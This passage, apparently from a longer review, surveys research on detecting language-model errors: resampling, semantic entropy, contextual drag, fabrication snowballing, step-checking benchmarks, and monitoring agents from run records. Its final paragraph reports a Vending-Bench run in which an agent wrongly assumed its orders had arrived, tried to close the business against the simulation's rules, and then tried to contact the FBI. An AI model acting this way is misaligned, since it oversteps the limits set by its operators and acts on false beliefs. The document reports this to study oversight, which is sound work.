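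Zollicoffer and colleagues propose a detector that uses the traces without their final answers. It measures surface signs such as increasing hedging, uneven step lengths and a lack of shared vocabulary between samples. On unaltered traces, its average AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across the five models. Combining it with the best partner for each model, most consistently semantic entropy or a count of identical answers, raised this to 0.75–0.88, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence complement each other. The researchers stress that their detector doesn't check whether any step is valid. A set of traces could have a steady tone, similar vocabulary and the same answer, and still contain a step that doesn't follow from the one before, which can only be found by reading the steps together.

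## When every sample repeats the same error

Agreement between samples is evidence of truth only if the samples could have disagreed. Sometimes they could not, either because the model has learned something false and repeats it in every sample, or because the samples all continue a text that already contains the error.

Suppose the bridge answer also states that a town must hold a public hearing before it closes a road. No such rule exists, but the model picked it up from its training text, so ten new accounts of the meeting may all repeat it. Starting again from the minutes would expose the March sentence but not the false rule about hearings.

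### Mistakes that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors catch self-consistent errors. They had each model answer science and trivia questions, once at temperature 0 and 15 times at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, judged by the two-way entailment test that semantic entropy also uses. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would still give it in all 15 samples 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), so more samples would have exposed some of these errors.

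The researchers then built two test sets for each model. In one, all the wrong answers were self-consistent, and in the other they all varied. The sets had equal numbers of wrong answers and equal numbers of right ones. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two collections of questions:

| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
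| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True), asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy also had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.46. The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, since the researchers selected these errors because the samples agreed. If every self-consistent error had zero entropy, and 8% of right answers had higher entropy because their samples varied a little, the AUROC would be 0.46.

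The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't depend on agreement between samples. They all did worse on self-consistent errors too, including the classifier that reads hidden states. These errors apparently resemble right answers in several ways, so an observer can't expect to catch them by switching to another measure of the same model's confidence.

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer mistakes, but resampling will miss a larger share of them. These were 2024 models answering short questions from memory, so the trend may not hold for current models that are given sources. The researchers suspect the cause is common misconceptions in the training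 data or biases from later training, but they tested neither explanation.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that models were more likely to repeat the same error across samples when they reasoned before answering. The study used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without reasoning. Switching reasoning on or off doesn't change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so differences in size or training can't explain the results. The models answered each problem eight times, on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

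Althoubi measured how alike the wrong answers were with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers to a problem, nₐ is how many of them gave the particular answer a, and the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. Suppose a model says eight times when the council will vote, and gives the right answer, June, three times. The five wrong answers could fall in several ways:

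| Wrong answers | Collision index | Semantic entropy of all eight | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, April 2, May 1 | (2 + 2 + 0)/20 = 0.2 | 1.32 | June |
| March 4, April 1 | (12 + 0)/20 = 0.6 | 0.97 | March |
| March 5 | 20/20 = 1 | 0.66 | March |

In every row, the model is right three times in eight. As the wrong answers converge, the entropy falls, which makes the question look safer. The convergence also changes the majority vote from right to wrong.

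With reasoning switched on, the collision index rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five sets of problems), by a median of 0.13. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, the smaller model's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Several of the increases are too uncertain to be strong evidence individually, but ten in the same direction would be unlikely if reasoning had no effect.

A reasoning model gets fewer problems wrong, and the ones it still gets wrong may have a more tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left. Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of different answers to the mathematics problems by about a third to a half. This is weaker evidence, because a model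 with fewer wrong answers would produce fewer different answers anyway.

The same models also had fewer problems on which a wrong answer could easily win the vote. Althoubi counted the problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than half of its samples. Their share averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall accuracy of voting.

Agreement between samples also remained useful for detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.87–0.96 without reasoning and 0.81–0.94 with it, depending on the model and the type of problem. Reasoning leaves fewer errors to find, but resampling is slightly worse at finding them. Weighting votes by the models' own confidence didn't make up for this. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority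 vote.

These results don't necessarily contradict Hägele and colleagues' finding that answers scatter more as models reason for longer. Their measure includes the scatter between right and wrong answers, whereas the collision index ignores the right ones. The model in the earlier example that was right 27 times in 30 had a high error-incoherence, but its collision index would be 1 because its three wrong answers were the same. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer reasoning with shorter, while Althoubi compared reasoning with none.

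### Samples that continue a drifted text

The model doesn't consistently make the mistake in the March sentence, but the mistake becomes hard to detect when new samples have it in their prefix. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much wrong text affects new attempts. They gave 11 models problems with one or two wrong solutions and told the models to check each solution before writing a new one. They used problems that other models in the study sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

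One wrong solution reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics from 51% to 18%, averaged over four problem sets. Accuracy fell much less for the strongest models, from 86% to 83% for GPT-5 and from 96% to 94% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, to test whether the new solutions also resembled the wrong ones. A program can represent each solution as a tree of operations and measure similarity by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were more similar to that attempt than solutions written without it. This held even when the attempt was labeled wrong in the prompt, so telling a model to disregard an error does not work as well as removing it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell,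 while the accuracy of a majority vote among independent answers rose with the number of answers.

### When one fabrication follows another

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed this process within single texts. Qwen3 models of several sizes wrote freely on 401 topics. Claude then split each text into claims and searched the web for support. Below, "fabrication" means a claim for which Claude found no support.

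At each token, Chakrabarti compared the model with a stronger one, which the paper calls an oracle. For a possible next token x, the gap between them is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p is the model's probability and q is the stronger model's. Suppose that after "funding approved in", the model gives "March" and "June" 0.5 each, while the stronger model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The gap is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for "March" and log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for "June". Its average, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is 0.51, and its variance is 1.21. The average shows how far the two models disagree overall. The variance, which the paper calls risk, shows how much depends on which token the program happens to draw.

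At the first fabrication in a text, the average gap, its spread and the model's own uncertainty about the next token all rose sharply. The model's uncertainty halved within about one token, while the average gap and the spread took roughly three to five. For a few words, the model's next token was easy to predict even though its predictions still differed from the stronger model's. Chakrabarti argues that detectors based on a model's own samples miss this stage because they measure only the model's uncertainty. But the delay lasts only about a phrase, so it seems too short to explain errors several sentences later. The false claim itself, which stays in the prefix, explains those more easily.

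The study also measured how often one fabrication followed another. A text on an obscure topic may contain nothing but fabrications, so the main comparison used only texts with both supported and unsupported claims:

| Model size (parameters) | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after a fabrication | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
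| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with size, and Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster. But in every model except the smallest, the fabrication rate is about 20 points higher after a fabrication than after a sound claim. Among those models, the ratio rises because both rates fall with size while the difference between them stays about the same, so a reader is still better off with a larger model. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate snowballing, because neighbouring claims are often about the same detail, and a model that lacks one fact about a minor battle will probably lack the next.

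An intervention provides better evidence of cause. While a model wrote, a program used the stronger model to adjust the writing model's probabilities where the two sharply disagreed. This reduced the spread of the gap without changing its average. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the text fell by 35–74% across six models from three families. Chakrabarti describes this as an upper limit, because the method needs the stronger model at every step and the study picked the best setting for each model afterwards.

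### Why semantic entropy fell on later fabrications

Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first fabrication in a text, which is the most relevant result for someone with only the text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Across the four models, follow-on fabrications were also nearly four times as numerous as first ones (10,900 compared with 2,858).

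Chakrabarti based these figures on 25 fresh answers to the original prompt, none of which continued from the false text. Chakrabarti sorted the answers by whether they supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither, then calculated the entropy from the sizes of the three groups. This suggests a simpler reason for the fall: most fresh answers may never mention the subject of a late claim.

Suppose 25 fresh accounts of the council meeting divide as follows:

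| Claim | Support | Contradict | Neither | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the funding in March | 2 | 15 | 8 | 0.87 |
| The school should write to parents by 20 March | 0 | 1 | 24 | 0.17 |

The second claim has low entropy even though no account supports it, because 24 accounts that don't mention the letter form one large group. An observer who counts supporting accounts, as in SelfCheckGPT, would find two for the first claim and none for the second, and would flag both. The observer would still need to ask a follow-up question about the letter, since a true detail can also lack support.

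The study scored only fabrications in this test, so it shows that their average entropy fell but not how well the measure still separated them from sound claims. The four models had at most 8 billion parameters, ran without reasoning and wrote from memory. Nobody checked Claude's labels by hand. The gap also depends on which stronger model is used, and that model can itself be wrong. However, the pattern at the first fabrication was similar with a larger Qwen model and with DeepSeek-V3. Someone who has only the text can't compute the gap.

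### Where to restart

These results make the choice of starting point important. Someone checking the bridge answer could restart in three places:

| Restart from | What the model receives | What agreement can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | The minutes and the request for a two-page account | The claim follows from the minutes, or the model has a settled mistake |
| A neutral question about one claim | The minutes and "When does the council decide on the repair money?" | The same, but for that claim only |
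| The current prefix | The minutes, the request and the answer as far as the fourth paragraph | The claim fits the text before it, which may be false |

Restarting from the original question is the best test of whether the model lost the thread by accident. But each new account takes as much computation to generate as the original text, and it may not mention the letter to parents.

A neutral question makes the model address the point, as long as the wording doesn't reveal the claim or anything that led up to it. If the observer asks "When does the eight-week closure start?", the model may supply a date, whereas "What do the minutes say about closing the bridge?" lets it answer that the minutes set no date.

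Sampling continuations from the current prefix is the weakest test of truth, but it can still reveal problems. If ten continuations of a sound paragraph all differ widely, the next part of the text depends heavily on chance and deserves a closer look. A continuation that corrects an earlier sentence is a stronger warning, because the model has contradicted its own prefix.

An observer could also look for the drift by sampling continuations from different points in the text. Ten continuations from the end of the third paragraph might mostly mention the June vote, while ten from just after the March sentence all describe work in April. That change would suggest that the drift began with the March sentence. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this method should work better on weaker models, since the strongest ones often recovered from a wrong start. It would fail where several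 earlier passages each contributed to the drift, as Li and colleagues found in many conversations.

The model could repeat the invented rule about public hearings after every one of these restarts, because the error comes from the model itself rather than the prompt. An observer has to change the question or the model to expose it.

### Changing the question

Kim and colleagues tested how often rewording a question helps. They took trivia and factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and asked each one in 30 equivalent wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. For 62–64% of these questions, at least one attempt was right. Ordinary resampling would also have corrected some of the answers, so the improvement isn't all due to rewording.

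About ten rewordings gave nearly the same classification of errors as 30. But for a typical question of this kind, only 13% of the rewordings with Llama and 17% with Gemma produced the right answer. If the rewordings were independent, ten of them would produce at least one right answer 75–84% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the answer would then see one or two replies that differ from eight or nine wrong ones. A majority vote would usually pick the wrong answer, so the disagreement is useful as a reason to check a source.

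Letting the model admit ignorance had a larger effect. When every instruction asked for a direct answer, 36% of the wrong answers were confident errors that persisted through every rewording, and on only 2% of the questions did the model admit doubt and never answer correctly. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the confident errors fell to 4% and the admissions of doubt rose to 32%. So the model would express doubt about most of the errors that had looked settled if the prompt allowed it. Before relying on this, an observer would need to know how often the same instruction leads the model to express doubt about right answers.

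The researchers also retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the methods rely on some measure of uncertainty. With the direct instructions, these seven scored the wrong answers as follows:

| Type of wrong answer | Average suspicion, 0 to 1 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted uncertainty | 0.61 | 23% |
| Confident, wrong under every rewording | 0.54 | 34% |
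| Confident, right under some rewording | 0.43 | 36% |

The methods did best on answers in which the model admitted uncertainty, which a reader can see without a detector. When the model could say "I don't know", the few confident errors that remained were the hardest to catch, and the detectors missed 50% of them. Miss rates varied widely across methods, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points, so the exact order of difficulty is uncertain. The models are also small by current standards. But a detector that scores well on a mixture of all three types may do so largely because it catches answers that admit uncertainty.

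Rearranging a question can also expose agreement that has little to do with its content. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of difficult science questions even though more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is rough because the students who ran the model did not record its exact version. In a separate test, Ding shuffled the answer options, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement had evidently been about an option's position.

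### Asking a different model

A second model may not have learned the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If that figure were typical, putting each question to a model from another developer would expose most self-consistent errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option much more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or a design, and between more accurate models. It reached 97% for two related Llama models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

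The figures are compatible because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose the first model has settled mistakes on 100 questions. The second model gets 85 of them right, repeats the first model's error on 10 and makes a different error on 5. The overlap is then 10% of the first model's mistakes, but 67% of the cases where both are wrong. Multiple-choice questions also raise the second figure because they offer only a few wrong options.

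So disagreement from a second model is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring than it seems, especially between two strong or closely related models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on difficult science questions, taking five samples from each model. Among pairings of samples where at least one was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

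Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. This included most of the questions that the vote got wrong, but an observer would have needed the text of the law to recognise the right answer.

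## Giving the reasoning to a second model

To find where an argument goes wrong, a second model has to read the reasoning, because comparing final answers can't locate the error. It receives a problem and a numbered solution, then names the first step that is wrong or doesn't follow, or reports that every step is sound.

The second model looks for the first wrong step because the steps after it are hard to judge. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that miscalculates x as 2 instead of 3. The algebra after that may be valid, but it uses a false value. If the rest of the text builds on the first error, the drift also begins there.

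### One false identity and three checks

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model reasoned as follows, in shortened form:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.

The third step is wrong because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The cosine of 208° is about −0.88, and that of 28° is about 0.88. The right answer is 152, since cos θ = cos(360° − θ). Another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found the error by testing the identity at 30°, where the two sides had opposite signs.

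Now suppose that the solution had used the false identity once more, to turn cos 28° into cos 152°. The two sign errors would cancel and the final answer would be right. The three kinds of check would then give different results:

| Check | False identity used once (n = 28) | False identity used twice (n = 152) |
|---|---|---|
| Step checker | Step 3 is wrong | Step 3 is wrong |
| Answer checker that knows the answer is 152 | Wrong, with no location | Right |
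| Ten fresh solutions, most of which give 152 | Disagreement | Agreement |

If the model had learned the false identity as a fact, resampling could miss the error, and so could a step checker that had learned the same identity.

### Four tests of increasing difficulty

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems that range from school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each, and the team kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

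The experts found errors in many solutions that had the right final answer, all of which an answer checker would have passed. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained errors for school problems, compared with 51.8% for the hardest set, Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues score a reader on two rates: how often it names the exact first error in a flawed solution, and how often it passes a sound one. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either rate is low. On the second-hardest set, OlympiadBench, the results included:

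| Reader | First error found | Sound solutions passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 80.2% | 95.6% | 87.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.4% | 54.6% | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8% | 58.4% | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.1% | 99.1% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 1.5% | 2.8 |

The last two models are useless because one passes nearly everything and the other rejects nearly everything. Even o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model and easily the best in the study, would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. It flags 4.4% of correct solutions, so if only 5% of solutions were flawed, about half of its flags would be wrong.

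These solutions rarely have more than 15 steps. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench to test readers on longer traces. Its 1,236 traces come from three early reasoning models and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens in 16 sections, and annotators marked each section that contained an error. The best reader, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of its flags were right. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview found 28% of the faulty sections. All the readers are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do on the same traces.

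*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours judging 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it lacked a necessary justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

Models that had done well on ProcessBench did badly here. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a checker trained for such work, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored 85.8 when it judged each step but 69.7 when it had to name the first error. The same gap appears in records of agents' work, where the best model in *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8% of cases.

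The most demanding tests come from 2026. In one of them, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The model then checked one block at a time, assuming the results that block relied on were true. In a final call, the model decided which objections were serious.

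In one Olympiad solution, an early proposition shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly assumes from this that all the nonzero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition but has members of both signs. In the rewritten version, the proposition and the lemma's argument were in the same block, and the model detected the error.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary reading of the whole proof on three collections:

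- On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps with either method after eight runs. The block method flagged 28% fewer sound steps.
- On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the same model missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.
- On 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that expert referees had identified, and 77% of its flags were right. An ordinary reading found 54%, with 76% of flags right.

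The last collection has only 24 errors, so the methods differ by about three errors. Still, the results show that a 2026 model could find most of the errors in new research mathematics without raising an overwhelming number of false alarms. However, the researchers had left out proofs on which the referees disagreed, and those may be harder for a model too.

### One step at a time or the whole trace

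A model that gets the whole trace at once can use later steps as evidence about earlier ones, but it may not check every step closely. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first error with asking for a verdict on every step. Asking for a verdict on every step raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. It lowered the score of a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6, so both prompts are worth trying with a given model.

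Showing the second model a single step on its own gives it too little context, because the step's premises are elsewhere. In Barkallah and colleagues' comparison, judging steps alone and judging them with the full solution attached both gave a worse balance between errors found and false alarms than using the blocks did.

Reading strictly forwards has a different weakness, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to correct. A wrong step can look plausible when it appears and cause a visible problem only later, so the first step that a reader rejects may come after the real error. Their method works in three stages:

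1. For each step, a model judges whether it follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it.
2. If the step passes the first test but fails the second, the model splits that part of the trace into smaller steps and looks again.
3. The model lists up to five possible origins of the problem, rewrites each one, and uses the results to choose between them.

On medical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B, looking backwards located 40% of first errors, compared with 28% for a method that only reads forwards. But the share of sound traces passed fell from 82% to 71%. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on school mathematics, the share of errors located rose by one percentage point. Looking backwards seems to help most when the checking model is weak or the subject allows many plausible mistakes, and it can produce more false alarms.

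### What else to give the reader

If a solution's final answer differs from the reference answer, the reader knows that the solution contains an error, but not where. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts reference solutions because the experts hesitated over problems they did not know how to solve. Giving the reader only the final answer is riskier, because a reader who sees that a solution reached the right answer may check it less carefully, and on the hardest problems half of such solutions contained an error. Open-ended proofs have no short answer to compare.

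For a text based on documents, the sources matter more, because without the minutes a step checker would probably pass the bridge answer.

Longer reasoning also helps. On Hard2Verify, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at judging steps on its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 on its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that many quick judgements can't replace one careful one, because each step depends on those before it.

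### Choosing the reader

A model often judges its own traces poorly. He and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on other models' traces. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ 32B recognised flawed reasoning in 44.1% of cases when another model had written it and in 17.3% when QwQ had written it. *RiddleBench* attributes this gap to the model's bias towards confirming its own views.

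There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. A model's own flawed traces come from problems it got wrong, so it may lack what it needs to see the mistake, but it may well be able to solve some of the problems another model got wrong.

Hard2Verify shows why it is hard to tell whether a model favours its own solutions or the errors in them are harder to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also missed more errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. Favouritism could explain both results, but GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors were probably harder to see.

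These tests also don't show that models prefer their own style. A researcher could test that by having a third model reword each trace without changing its steps, then checking whether the reader's verdicts change. Whatever the cause, a reader from another developer is the safer choice. A sibling model is a weaker substitute because related models tend to share mistakes.

The second model can be a general model with a prompt or a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. Process reward models are often small and need little compute, but their quality depends on how their developers labelled the training steps. Math-Shepherd, an early one, was trained on automatic labels that rated each step by how often solutions continuing from it reached the right final answer, so a false step that often led to the right answer got a good label. Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5 on ProcessBench,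 while a process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels averaged 56.5.

Labels still matter in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a checker trained on automatic pseudo-labels, while the best checker in its comparison had learned from a large additional set of step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids labels by training a checker to reproduce a general model's judgements, which saves money but gives the checker no independent evidence about what is true. For difficult material, a strong general model with a good prompt currently has a better record than a trained checker.

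### Longer traces and harder problems

Models given a whole trace to check do worse as the trace gets longer. On DeltaBench, their scores were noticeably lower for traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than for traces of 1,000–3,000. Trained step checkers, which score sections in order, were less affected by length but scored lower overall.

Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the reasoning using sums over triangles of numbers. With Llama 3.3 70B, the score of a forward-reading method fell from 99.4 at the smallest size to 46.6 at the largest, while that of their own backward-looking method fell from 98.4 to 56.5. The backward-looking method did better only on the longer problems, where an error can spread further before it shows.

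Longer traces also produce more false alarms, as they do for human readers. If a model wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in 64% of sound 50-step traces.

A reader's ability to solve problems limits its ability to check solutions. On Hard2Verify, models that were stronger in mathematics were generally better readers, and the weakest accepted nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues nevertheless conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, because models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this comparison sets a low bar, since a model that wrote 60% of its steps correctly would also judge 60% of them correctly by accepting them all. To do better, it only has to catch a few errors without rejecting as many sound steps.

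A model that can solve a problem can't necessarily judge whether a solution is correct. Barkallah and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which Gemini Deep Think, which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

### Errors that the trace corrects

Suppose the cosine trace continues after n = 28. The model's check shows that cos 28° is positive and cos 568° is negative, so it returns to step 3, replaces the identity and gets 152. A reader looking for the first error should still name step 3, but the trace has not drifted, because its conclusion no longer depends on that step.

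Training sets for step checkers use different rules to label mistakes and the steps that follow them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) labels a step incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it, even when the final answer is right. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a later step incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. The two rules are compatible, and together they would mark step 3 and the answer 28 as wrong and the repair as right.

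An observer needs to know whether the final answer still relies on the faulty step. One way to find out is to work backwards from the answer and list the steps it needs. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar by having a model link each checkable step to its premises, so that a person can trace an error forwards to everything that depends on it.

A phrase such as "wait, let me check" is poor evidence that the model fixed an error. In DeltaBench, annotators judged about 68% of reflections useless. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflections mostly confirm the answer the model already had, and *FoE* (2026) found that they remove very few of the errors in a trace. Confirming a right answer does no harm, but a reader should look for a changed step before deciding that a trace has recovered.

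A correction can also be incomplete. The model might replace the identity in step 3 but still use the 28 in a later calculation. A first-error checker would report the same step for this trace and the fully repaired one, although the model has lost the thread only in the incompletely corrected trace.

### Following a trace as it grows

An observer who wants to stop a model early can't wait for the finished trace. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a detector that updates its output after every sentence. It reads the model's hidden states, so someone with only the text can't use it.

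A text reader can borrow its separation of two questions: whether the current step introduces something false or unsupported, and whether false premises now dominate the reasoning so far. In the traces of DeepSeek's small distilled model, 14% of steps introduced a fault, but the reasoning was in a corrupted state at 28% of steps. Many steps therefore introduced no fault themselves but rested on something false, like the school-bus detour in the bridge answer. After a correction, the reasoning can be judged sound again.

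Claude 4.5 supplied the labels, and people reviewed a sample. The detector's AUROC for faulty steps was 0.87–0.93 across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the trace to 0.82 in the last, so the detector got worse at telling faulty steps from sound ones. Yet at a fixed threshold, it caught more than 80% of the faulty steps in the last third and only about a third of those in the first.

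These results are compatible because faults are rarer and produce weaker signals early on, so a threshold that suits the whole trace is too high for the beginning. Missed early faults do the most harm, since everything later can build on them. A lower threshold at the start would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. It is not known whether a model reading the text shows the same pattern.

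### Invented faults and missing reasons

A second model can hallucinate too. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did but also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

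In later work, models still often report faults that don't exist, as when GPT-4o and QwQ rejected sound solutions. Some systems deliberately accept such false flags. Chen and colleagues' tool flags a factual claim whenever its web search finds conflicting evidence or no evidence, and leaves the user to dismiss the mistaken flags. Barkallah and colleagues reject a step if any of several runs flags it, so using more runs catches more real errors but also produces more false flags.

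A second check can remove some of these. The proof checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has to confirm each error before it rejects a proof, and it reopens the step if the objection turns out to be wrong. Its developers added this stage to prevent pedantic rejections. An observer can similarly ask the reader for a counterexample, such as 30° for the false identity, which a person can check without following the whole argument.

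Weaker models more often make the opposite mistake and accept claims without enough support. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct. In another solution, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a proof by cases that left out a case. People in Park and colleagues' experiment also missed omissions most often, so a model may not catch the omissions a human reader misses unless the prompt asks what each step needs and where the text supplies it.

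Persuasive wording might make such gaps easier to miss, but the evidence is indirect. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that giving a detector the model's reasoning sometimes made it worse at recognising false answers. They suggest that such detectors rely on superficial patterns in the reasoning. However, their detectors read hidden states, and the study did not compare different wordings of the same argument.

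Rewriting a trace as bare premises and conclusions, as Barkallah and colleagues do, should remove much of the persuasive wording. But the model doing the rewriting may quietly repair a flawed step or introduce a new error, so the researchers have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences before checking it.

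## Overseeing an agent from the record of its run

Suppose the resident uses an agent that opens the council's minutes, writes the bridge answer and emails the school about the closure. The record of the run contains both the minutes and the email, so an observer can compare them and see that the council postponed its vote. A second model checking a mathematical argument has to rely mostly on its own knowledge, but one checking an agent's run can also compare claims with text that the agent didn't write.

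Agents also make oversight harder. A run can last for hundreds of steps, where a step is one action and its result, and most runs may be sound, so even a careful monitor can raise more false alarms than true ones. A correct alarm may also come too late, for example after a school has read an email the agent sent.

### How small errors derail long tasks

Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench* to test how long agents can keep doing a simple job. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day, and a full run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs that derailed. In one of Claude's runs, the agent assumed that its orders had arrived before they had, so it failed to restock the machine. It then decided to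 close the business, which the simulation did not allow, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

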